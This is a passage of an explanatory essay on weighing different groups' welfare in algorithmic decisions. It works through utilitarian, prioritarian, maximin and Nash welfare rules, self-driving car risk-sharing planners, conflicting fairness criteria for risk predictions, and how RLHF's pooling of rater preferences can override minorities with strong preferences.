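Benefits could also be measured by counting noticeable steps in happiness. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons between people, using the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If each step counts equally, the scale favours people who can perceive finer differences.

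Sen objects more generally to scales of happiness or desire, because people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want little and to enjoy small achievements, although they are still deprived. Residents of B who have never had a doctor on call at night might rate their service as highly as A's residents rate theirs. Sen would instead compare what people are able to do, taking into account that some need more resources than others to live equally well. A disabled resident of B may need transport as well as an appointment. This approach avoids counting people as well off because they expect little, but the designer still has to decide how much each ability matters relative to the others.

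Research on language models also relies on such choices. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) aim to train models on the average utility of a population and cite Harsanyi's theorem in support. Their model sets the utility of one option to zero for every user and assumes that random variation in choices has the same distribution for everyone. Together these assumptions put all users on one scale, so a user who chooses more consistently is treated as having stronger preferences. They do not establish how well training recovers those strengths from human choices.

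### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, say 100 units from an apple that gives an ordinary person 1. A planner that maximises total welfare would give it every apple, even if other people starved, as long as its gains exceeded their losses.

The monster's advantage depends on which practical scale is used. On a money scale, it has no special claim unless it can pay, but a billionaire with ordinary feelings can outbid everyone. QALYs limit its benefit to 1 per year, although a creature that could live for 10,000 healthy years would still outweigh more than a hundred people. Counting noticeable steps in happiness sets no such limit. The 0-to-1 scale removes the monster's advantage. If ten apples are available and each adds the same benefit,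 every apple is worth 0.1 to the monster and 0.1 to anyone else.

This protection has a drawback, because a rule that always ignores large differences between people will also ignore urgent needs. Suppose the goods are doses of morphine, and one patient has severe burns while another has a mild headache. The patient with burns may really gain 100 times as much from a dose, but the 0-to-1 scale gives both patients the same claim.

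It may also be unclear whether someone is a utility monster. In the second version of the clinic figures, B's residents seem to gain ten times as much as in the first, and a planner that maximises total welfare gives them plan R. They may feel everything more intensely, or somebody may have recorded their benefits in a smaller unit. Their choices would be the same in either case, so the designer needs other evidence, such as symptoms, survival rates or what residents can no longer do when ill, and must judge how much each one matters.

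## Which rule should weigh one group's gain against another's loss?

Even if a point of benefit is worth the same in both districts, the planner still needs a rule for weighing one district's gain against the other's loss. The main candidates are total welfare, priority to the worse off, maximin and Nash welfare. These rules require different comparisons between people and different amounts of computation. A designer also has to consider whether their results are morally acceptable.

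### Total welfare and priority to the worse off

Maximising total welfare is impartial, because a point of welfare counts the same whoever receives it. It will also probably leave nearly everyone better off in the long run if a planner makes many decisions and each resident wins some and loses others. This second argument fails when the same people keep losing, as B's residents may, because they are only a fifth of the population.

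Maximising total welfare is hardest to defend when many tiny gains outweigh one person's terrible loss. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones, a worker at a television station, is trapped under fallen equipment that is giving him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him at once only by interrupting a football match that a great many people are watching. Suppose waiting lowers Jones's welfare by 1,000 points, and the interruption lowers the welfare of each of a million viewers by 0.01. The viewers' losses add up to 10,000, so maximising total welfare means leaving Jones where he is until the match ends. Assigning a higher figure to Jones's pain would not change the result if there were enough viewers.

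Prioritarians, such as the philosopher Derek Parfit, hold that a gain matters more the worse off the recipient is. A planner could apply this view by adding up the square roots of people's benefits. Raising someone from 1 to 4 then counts as much as raising someone else from 9 to 16, although the second gain is more than twice as large. The view's main attraction is that it favours the worse off without valuing equality for its own sake. Someone who values equality for its own sake has to see something good in A's residents losing benefits even if nobody gains. Critics call this "levelling down". A prioritarian sees nothing good in it, because a loss that benefits nobody lowers the sum of square roots.

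Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a serious objection in 2009 about decisions that affect only one person. Suppose a patient can choose between a guaranteed 5 points and a treatment that is equally likely to leave her with 10 points or with 1, an average of 5.5. She prefers the treatment, and nobody else is affected. The square roots average about 2.08 for the treatment and 2.24 for the alternative, so the planner would refuse her what she reasonably wants. It could take the square root of her expected benefit instead, but then it would give no extra weight to people who end up badly off through bad luck. Giving priority to the worse off also doesn't fully solve Jones's problem, because it only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh him.

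### Maximin and Nash welfare

Under maximin, the planner can answer any complaint from the worst-off group by pointing out that every other plan would have left somebody at least as badly off. John Rawls argued in 1971 that people who did not know their place in society would choose principles that protect the worst position, in case it turned out to be theirs. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who is equally likely to be anyone, would instead choose the plan with the highest average utility.

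Maximin can require large losses for tiny gains. Suppose one plan gives each of A's 80 residents 100 points and each of B's 20 residents 3, while another gives everyone 3.1. Maximin requires the second plan, so each resident of A loses 96.9 points and each resident of B gains 0.1. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and wrote that it did not apply to small-scale matters such as how a doctor should treat patients. A designer who uses maximin to run a clinic therefore needs a different argument for it from Rawls's.

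Nash welfare weighs proportional changes. Moving from P to Q cuts A's benefit by a fifth and triples B's, which raises Nash welfare even though A has four times as many people. Moving from Q to R cuts A's benefit by a quarter and only doubles B's, which lowers Nash welfare. The rule is named after the mathematician John Nash, who showed in 1950 that a few plausible conditions on bargaining lead to the agreement with the largest product of gains. The best argument for it is therefore that it selects a compromise both sides could accept.

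But bargaining favours whoever can best do without an agreement. In the earlier case, A already has a hospital worth 5 points, so the gains are (5, 1) under P, (3, 3) under Q and (1, 6) under R. Nash welfare measured on these gains is now highest for Q, and A gets a better deal because of its existing advantage. The rule also fails when anyone gains nothing. A vaccine that protects 99 residents and does nothing for one has a Nash welfare of 0, the same as no vaccine at all.

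### One formula for the four rules

The p-mean formula that Nguyen and Elbassioni studied covers all four rules. With each group weighted by its share of the population, it becomes

W = (Σ sᵢ × uᵢᵖ)^(1/p), summed over all groups

where sᵢ is group i's share and uᵢ is its mean benefit. As before, p = 1 gives the average, p = 0 Nash welfare and p = −∞ maximin. Every finite p below 1 gives some priority to the worse off, and p = 0.5 ranks plans as the square roots do. For the clinic plans, W comes to:

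| p | P | Q | R | Best plan | Value of a point to someone half as well off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.0 | P | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.0 | P | 1.4 |
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.0 | Q | 2 |
| −1 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Q and R tie | 4 |
| −2 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 | R | 8 |
| −∞ | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | R | no limit |

P wins when p is above about 0.13, Q wins between there and −1, and R wins below −1.

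Few officials have an opinion about the exponent p, but they can say how much more a small gain should count for one person than for someone twice as well off. The last column gives this ratio, which is 2^(1−p). P is best if officials put the ratio below about 1.8, Q if they put it between 1.8 and 4, and R if they put it above 4. Officials who agree only that it lies between 2 and 3 can therefore choose Q.

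Using a single p means assuming that the answer is the same at every level of benefit. Someone might reasonably answer 2 for shorter waiting times and 10 for insulin, and no single p fits both answers. Some of the counterexamples also apply to the formula. With any finite p, enough viewers still outweigh Jones as long as his benefit stays above zero. When p is 0 or less, Nguyen and Elbassioni follow the usual convention that W is 0 if anyone has nothing, so the vaccine problem arises for all those values of p.

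### Counting people or counting groups

Without the population shares in the formula, the planner's choice can depend on how people are divided into groups. Suppose the planner instead gives the two districts equal weight and adds their mean benefits. The totals are 11 for P, 11 for Q and 12 for R, so it picks R. The council then divides A into four neighbourhoods of 20 people, each with the same mean benefit as A had. The totals become 41, 35 and 30, and the same rule picks P, although nobody's benefit has changed.

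Giving the two districts equal weight gives each resident of B four times the weight of a resident of A. If A is divided into four neighbourhoods, all five areas have 20 people, so equal weight per area gives everyone the same weight. Weighting by population share gives the same result before and after the division, because the four neighbourhoods' shares of 0.2 each add up to A's 0.8.

A designer can have good reasons to give groups equal weight. Some federations give each state the same number of seats in one chamber of parliament, and a small community whose language is dying out may have a stronger claim than its size suggests. But the designer must then define what counts as a group, or any community could double its weight by splitting in two.

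Population shares don't help when benefits vary within a group. A's mean of 6 under R might come from 72 people with 6.5 points each and 8 people in an outlying village with 1.5 each. Maximin picks R when applied only to the two districts. If the village counts as a third group, R's lowest benefit is 1.5, and maximin picks Q, assuming Q benefits everyone within a district equally. Treating each person as a separate group would avoid the problem in principle, but the planner rarely knows each person's benefit, and under maximin one mistaken record could decide the plan for everyone.

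Whoever defines the groups can therefore decide the outcome. Council officials are an obvious choice, but they may already have a favourite plan. Residents know better which differences matter to them, though well-organised groups are more likely to be recognised. Anti-discrimination law provides a list the planner cannot alter, with characteristics such as race and disability, but it may leave out people whose only disadvantage is living far from a bus route. A sensible precaution is to fix the groups before anyone has seen the plans' scores, then repeat the calculation with other reasonable divisions. If a different plan wins, officials have a moral decision to make and should make it openly.

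### Fair chances and fair results

A welfare rule can apply to people's chances or to what they end up with. Diamond's objection to Harsanyi, about the two patients and the single dose, depends on this difference. Suppose each patient has 10 points of welfare with the dose and 1 without it. The total is 11 whoever gets the dose, and the expected total from a coin toss is also 11, so there is no reason to toss a coin if the aim is to maximise total welfare.

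Nash welfare also rates a coin toss no better than picking a patient if the planner applies it to final results. Giving the dose to either patient scores √(10 × 1), or about 3.16, and the toss scores the average of the two outcomes, which is the same. If the planner applies the rule to expected benefits instead, each patient's expected benefit under the toss is 5.5, so the toss scores 5.5 and beats picking.

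Scoring chances also has drawbacks. Suppose the hospital has no dose yet and is waiting for a delivery that is equally likely to contain two doses or none. Each patient again has an even chance, so the delivery also scores 5.5. Someone who cares about equal results will prefer the delivery to the coin toss, because both patients share the same fate. Someone who wants to be sure of saving at least one patient will prefer the toss. A planner that considers only each patient's chances must rate the two equally.

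Once the coin has landed, giving the winner the dose scores 3.16 and tossing again scores 5.5, so a planner that recalculates from scratch will keep tossing and never treat anyone. To prevent this, the designer has to make the planner account for the chance both patients have already had.

### Which compromise do people prefer?

Philosophers mostly test welfare rules against their own intuitions about a few cases. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults instead. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted opinions on three proposals, and they chose the "best compromise" between three groups. In one scenario, each group had 33 people and the proposals would cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

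| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum (total welfare) is highest for the second proposal, and the product (Nash welfare) is highest for the third. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life.

When the two rules disagreed, participants favoured the product. Among those who saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Among those who also saw charts, the product matched 67 to 76 per cent of responses, even when the only chart showed the sum as an area. The product also did better than maximin and a version of the sum with a deduction for inequality. Earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues cite found that people prefer a higher total to maximin.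 Together these results suggest that many people want some priority for the worse off, but much less than maximin gives them.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the product itself. When both rules favoured the same proposal, participants without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 responses, and guessing would have produced about 44, so they seem to have found the task hard. The word "compromise" may also have led people to choose the middle option. All three groups were the same size in the main experiment, so it didn't test how people would weigh 80 residents against 20.

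People may choose the third proposal simply because they dislike leaving a group with almost nothing. Suppose all three groups in the scenario already had a $50 discount and we included it in the product. The second proposal's product would then be 51 × 151 × 151 = 1,162,851, and the third's would be 101³ = 1,030,301. If participants still chose the third, the product would no longer explain their choice. Moore and colleagues do not claim that people multiply in their heads, and leave open how people reach their answers.

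In many decisions, the sum and the product give the same result. By the paper's rough estimates, they give different results in 17 per cent of randomly generated scenarios and in 0.7 per cent of cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Using the product instead of the sum would also have changed about 1.5 per cent of verdicts (1,521 of 98,694) from the Value Kaleidoscope, a system that lists the values for and against an action and adds up their weights.

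### Sharing out risk on the road

A self-driving car distributes risk whenever it chooses a path. If it moves away from a lorry to protect its passenger, it may pass closer to a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that combines several rules for sharing this risk.

At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates every road user's risk on each one. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate of harm depends on physical factors such as speed, mass and the angle of impact, and deliberately ignores age and gender. The planner first looks for paths that keep risk below a set maximum. Among those, it picks the one with the lowest cost, which includes travel time and comfort as well as this risk cost:

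J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

J_B is the average risk to all road users, so minimising it is the utilitarian part. J_E is the average gap between the risks of any two road users. J_M depends on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. J_R reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them, such as a pedestrian who runs in front of the car on purpose. No p-mean can include responsibility, because the formula uses only people's benefits, not how they got them.

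Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their ethical planner. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, they compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each kind of road user, the car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under the ethical one. The ethical planner shifted some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and reduced their risk by more than it raised the car's. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car because a collision hurts them more.

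The simulated accidents only partly supported this, because total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues blame inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They could not test the responsibility rule because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The ethical planner also applied several principles at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them protected the cyclists.

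The equality term also makes the planner vulnerable to the levelling-down objection. Suppose that on one path the cyclist's risk is 0.03 and the passenger's is 0.01. The average and the gap are both 0.02, so with equal weights the total is 0.04. On another path both have a risk of 0.03, so the average is 0.03, the gap is 0 and the total is 0.03. If the paths are otherwise alike, the planner chooses the second, which triples the passenger's risk without reducing the cyclist's.

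*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is a critical comment on the planner. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. When they do, a weighted sum still produces an answer, but the answer depends on the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights to a future social consensus.

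Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, later used the first three terms as a cost in reinforcement learning, with a multiplier to keep the cost within a limit. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so their method replays them more often during training. They report that it reduced ethical risk compared with baseline methods while maintaining driving performance. The cost treats all road users alike, but the reward deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting another vehicle.

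Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the 2022 planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A planner may calculate that the car has enough room to overtake through another driver's blind spot, but that driver does not know what the car is about to do. Their own planner therefore also estimates how uncertain others are about the car's movements. They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios with three objectives: the car's own risk, other people's risk, or the average of the two.

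Minimising the average risk, rather than only the car's own, raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst overall results, because it put the car in much greater danger without consistently making others much safer. The size of these effects is uncertain because all but 65 of the scenarios were hand-crafted, the other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand.

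None of the three cost formulas includes the number of people in a vehicle. These planners count a bus with 40 passengers as one road user, the same as a car with only a driver.

### When fairness criteria for predictions conflict

Some systems affect groups through predictions rather than by choosing between plans. Suppose the clinic predicts which patients will miss an appointment and books a second patient into the same slot. A patient whom the system wrongly flags turns up and has to wait. In district B the buses are unreliable, so half the patients miss their appointments, compared with a fifth in A:

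| Per 100 patients | District B | District A |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who miss the appointment | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Patients who turn up | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 80% | 80% |
| Missed cases (share of absent patients not flagged) | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate (share of those who turn up but have a flag) | 20% | 5% |

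Flags are equally reliable in both districts, and the system fails to flag the same share of patients who don't turn up. But a patient who does turn up is four times as likely to have been flagged in district B as in district A.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the designer cannot avoid this. With b for the base rate (the share of patients who miss their appointments), the figures must satisfy

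false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − missed cases)

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent for B and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5 per cent for A. If the designer lowers B's rate to 5 per cent and keeps the precision at 80 per cent, the system can flag only 10 of the 50 patients who will be absent. If the designer instead raises A's rate to 20 per cent and the system still catches 16 absent patients, half of A's flags will be wrong.

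Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the label were equally precise for both groups and the tool missed the same share of reoffenders in each, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

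Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: among people in a group who get a score of, say, 0.7, 70 per cent turn out to be positive cases.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out to be positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
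- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out to be negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the available data allow perfect prediction. Even coming close to all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so replacing the system with human judges would not remove the conflict.

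One reply, made by the philosopher Brian Hedden in 2021, is that unequal error rates need not be unfair. In a version of his example, everyone carries a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, either 0.8 or 0.2, and a system predicts heads for every coin marked 0.8. Half the people in one room have coins marked 0.8, compared with a fifth in another. Among people whose coins land tails, the system wrongly predicts heads for about 20 per cent in the first room and 6 per cent in the second. It has treated every coin according to its label, and it is hard to say whom it has wronged. Predictions about people are less clear-cut because they depend on which facts someone chose to record. If the clinic recorded which patients rely on the bus, it could identify B's reliable patients more often.

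Another reply is that an error's importance depends on what happens to flagged people. Chouldechova analyses harm in cases where a high score brings a stricter penalty, but she notes that some risk scores are used to direct help. If the clinic offered a lift to everyone with a flag, a wrong flag wouldn't harm the patient, and only patients who needed a lift and didn't get one would have a grievance. Designers can then count waits as burdens and lifts as benefits and apply a welfare rule to them, though they still have to choose a value of p.

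The mathematics also treats the base rates as fixed, but they can change. A better bus service that cut B's missed appointments to 20 per cent would remove the conflict without any change to the system. Measured base rates may also be wrong. These tools predict reoffending, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe as a future arrest. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the gap in the data overstates the gap in behaviour.

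## What happens to minorities when the objective is learned from pooled human judgements?

A designer who does not want to choose weights or a welfare rule can try to learn the objective from people's judgements instead. Developers of language models do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pools many people's choices between answers. But pooling also weighs one group against another, and it can favour an answer that a large minority strongly opposes, even when that answer lowers average utility.

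### From choices to a reward

RLHF begins with a language model that can already answer questions. Developers then take three steps:

1. They show raters a prompt with two answers from the model, and each rater picks the better one.
2. They train a reward model, a network that gives every answer a number, to predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
3. They train the language model to give answers with a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

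In the second step, the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, usually links the rewards to the choices. If r(X) is the reward of answer X, then

probability that a rater picks X over Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

When X and Y have equal rewards, the probability that X is chosen over Y is 50 per cent. It rises to 88 per cent when X's reward is 2 units higher and to 99.3 per cent when it is 5 units higher. Researchers also use the formula for a single person, with that person's utilities in place of the rewards, so someone who prefers X only slightly will sometimes pick Y.

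In the third step, write β for the strength of the penalty. The ideal result is a language model that gives each answer with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

With a small β, the language model nearly always gives the answer with the highest reward.

Developers normally fit one reward model to all the raters' choices. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) points out that this assumes the raters agree. If two groups want different things, the model treats their disagreement as noise, like one person's occasional change of mind.

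### When the majority cares less

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer X to answer Y by 2 units, and the other 40 per cent prefer Y by 5. The majority picks X 88.1 per cent of the time and the minority picks it 0.7 per cent of the time, so the share of pooled choices that favour X is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.531

The average difference in utility between X and Y is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8

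X wins 53 per cent of the choices, but Y is better by 0.8 units on average. The reward model scores X 0.125 higher than Y, which corresponds to X winning 53.1 per cent of the choices. If the original language model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives X 53 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 92 per cent with β = 0.05. Training can therefore make a model almost always give an answer that has only a narrow lead in the choices.

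The minority loses because a rater can only pick one answer per comparison. Its members already pick Y nearly every time, so if they cared ten times as much, X's share would fall only from 53.1 to 52.8 per cent. The majority's strength of preference matters more, because its members would pick Y more often if their preference for X were weaker. Y would win the pooled choices if the majority preferred X by less than about 1.6 units, but Y has the higher average utility whenever that preference is below 3.3 units.

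Aouad and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large. In their example, 70 per cent of people prefer one option by 1 unit and 30 per cent prefer the other by M units. The reward model sides with the 70 per cent however large M is. They also show that, when utilities are linear in an answer's features and the differences between answers are normally distributed, pooling weights each rater's preferences in proportion to the average variance of that rater's choices. A unit of preference therefore counts for far less when it belongs to someone with firm views. On one comparison, the variance is 0.105 for someone who picks an answer 88 per cent of the time and 0.007 for someone who picks it 99.3 per cent of the time.

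The clinic example gives the same result when B's benefits are recorded in the smaller unit, so that P, Q and R give B 10, 30 and 60 points. R then ranks first by total welfare, Q second and P last. If the residents vote on pairs of plans according to the Bradley-Terry formula, P gets 79 per cent of the votes against R and 70 per cent against Q, and Q gets 70 per cent against R. A reward model trained on these votes would rank the plans in the opposite order to total welfare.

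One can defend the pooled result as a majority decision in which nobody gets extra influence for having strong feelings or choosing more consistently. But a developer who describes the reward as a measure of what is best for people on average needs a different argument, because this one only defends majority rule.

### Why the other answers matter

With more than two answers, pooling does not even reliably follow the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, proves that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often each answer beats the others on the list. This is equivalent to the points-by-rank method, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

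Suppose raters compare every pair of answers equally often and the reward model can give each answer any reward. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually had. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the answers with the most wins get the highest rewards.

Now add a third answer, Z, to X and Y. The majority places Z ten units below Y, and the minority places it halfway between X and Y. The table gives each answer's wins per 100 comparisons:

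| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 53 | 63 | 116 |
| Y | 47 | – | 97 | 144 |
| Z | 37 | 3 | – | 40 |

The reward model ranks X above Y when the list contains only those two answers, but it ranks Y above X once Z is added, even though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Adding Z helps the minority here, but the majority would benefit from an added answer that it places between X and Y and that the minority detests. Whoever chooses which answers to compare can therefore influence which group prevails.

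Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain why strong preferences lose weight on longer lists of answers. Average utility uses each person's utility directly, while the Borda count first converts it into the share of other answers that the person values less. If utilities are roughly normally distributed, this conversion follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so very high and very low utilities count for less. In their example, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants (US federal grants for students in need), but preference learning gives this information too little weight.

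### When the reward contradicts every rater

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against standards from voting theory. One is Pareto optimality, Arrow's condition that a unanimous preference must prevail. Another is pairwise majority consistency, which says that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method should produce it. The paper proves that the Bradley-Terry method and broad generalisations of it fail basic axioms like these when the reward must be linear (a weighted sum of an answer's features).

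It may seem impossible for a method to override a unanimous preference, but a small case shows how it happens. Suppose answers differ only in accuracy and length. Every rater values a point of accuracy at 1. Nine raters in ten value a point of length at 2, and the tenth values it at −2. Raters always pick the answer they value more, and they see three kinds of comparison:

| How the first answer differs from the second | Share of comparisons | Raters who pick the first |
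|---|---|---|
| 1 point less accurate, 1 point longer | 45% | 90% |
| 1 point more accurate, 10 points longer | 45% | 90% |
| 1 point more accurate, same length | 10% | 100% |

The best-fitting linear reward is about −0.8 per point of accuracy and 0.3 per point of length, so it penalises a quality that every rater wants. Nine in ten raters pick the first answer in each of the two common kinds of comparison, so the first answer's reward should exceed the second's by a similar amount in both, even though the difference in length is ten times larger in one. These weights come closest to achieving this, but they wrongly predict that only 30 per cent of raters will pick the more accurate answer when the lengths are equal. Large reward models are much more flexible, so they may avoid this error.

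According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Ge and colleagues' 2024 paper adapted a voting rule to linear rewards to guarantee the axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm for learning a linear reward. The algorithm's rankings violated Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency less often than those of the linear Bradley-Terry method, on both synthetic and real preference data.

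These axioms prevent some strange results, but they do not protect a minority with strong preferences. When 60 per cent of raters prefer X to Y, pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to rank X first, however much the other 40 per cent lose.

### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, measures this kind of loss. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 5 means the method may achieve only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

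No method based on pooled choices can avoid distortion entirely, because populations with different preferences can produce the same percentages. Suppose every rater prefers X by 0.125 units. They pick X 53.1 per cent of the time, just as the mixed population above does. But X is the better answer on average for this population, while Y was better for the mixed one. A method that uses only the percentages will choose the same answer for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them.

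The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee rises as choices respond more sharply to utility, because people who always pick their favourite reveal nothing about how much they care. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the formula multiplies their differences by s, this lowest distortion is about s ÷ 2 when s is large.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best guarantee. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy, without relying on a single reward. RLHF does worse, with exponentially larger distortion when the trained model has to stay close to the original one, and unlimited distortion if the compared pairs are not drawn independently from one distribution. However, a worst-case guarantee does not make Nash learning better in every case. When 60 per cent of people prefer X and 40 per cent prefer Y, it always gives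 X, because X wins 53 per cent of comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues leave open whether a little extra information could lower the limit. Developers could, for example, ask raters which answers they would accept instead of which one they prefer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried this with 20 people in Malaysia, using 107 prompts on matters about which Malaysians of different backgrounds might disagree. For each prompt, three of the 20 people marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more raters. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the rest. The paper illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

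The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence of a hidden consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 per cent. If every judgement had been an independent draw with a 65 per cent chance of acceptance, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more accepted answers. The study does show that people often accept several answers, which a forced choice between two cannot record.

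### A separate reward model for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, argues that no single reward can align a model with sufficiently diverse preferences. The method trains a separate reward model for each group of raters. It then applies maximin, training the language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' expected rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

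Maximin needs comparable levels of benefit, but the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences in reward between answers. Ignoring the penalty, suppose each group gets a reward of 0 for the answer it likes less. If the model gives X with probability q, the majority gets 2q and the minority gets 5(1 − q). The lower reward is highest when the two are equal, at q = 5/7, so the model gives X about 71 per cent of the time. If a coin toss between the answers counts as 0 for each group instead, maximin has the model give each answer half the time. The raters' choices are the same in both cases, so the developer has to choose the zero points.

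Small groups also provide little data. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly until the minority made up about 20 per cent of the raters. A reward model trained on a few people's choices can be badly wrong, and a system trained to help this group will then optimise for the wrong goal.

Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups share some values. All raters' choices help train a shared layer that picks out relevant traits of an answer, and each group has its own weights on those traits. The method then applies maximin in the same way.

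They tested the method on three tasks: continuing film reviews, solving school maths problems and replying to a single message in a dialogue. They simulated the groups in the first two. In the review task, which used a small language model, the majority wanted short texts, and the minority's score gave 70 per cent of the weight to positive sentiment and 30 per cent to brevity. In the maths task, correct answers counted for 20 per cent of each group's score, and the rest depended on brevity for the majority and on detailed step-by-step explanation for the minority. The table gives the minority's average score in these two tasks:

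| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

For the reviews, a system that knew the groups' true preferences scored 0.808. Sharing helped most when the minority was very small. In the maths task, the minority did better with its own reward model once it reached 15 per cent, perhaps because the shared layer also carried over some of the majority's preference for short answers. These scores do not measure how much the majority gave up. The experiments also assumed that developers know which group each rater belongs to.

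Developers who do not know which group each rater belongs to can try to infer the groups from the raters' choices. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, did this for 60 simulated raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled reward model predicted 46.9 per cent of choices correctly, which is worse than guessing. Separate models for three inferred groups predicted 67.9 per cent, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The paper calls two of the groups minorities, but all three had 20 members, so the result is evidence about conflicting preferences and only weak evidence about small groups.

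### Counting agreements instead of matching percentages

Aouad and colleagues keep a single reward model and change how it learns. The usual training method fits the reward model to the percentage of raters who pick each answer. Their "sign estimator" counts only how often the model gives the higher score to the answer a rater picked. A strong preference therefore no longer distorts the result by making the percentages extreme.

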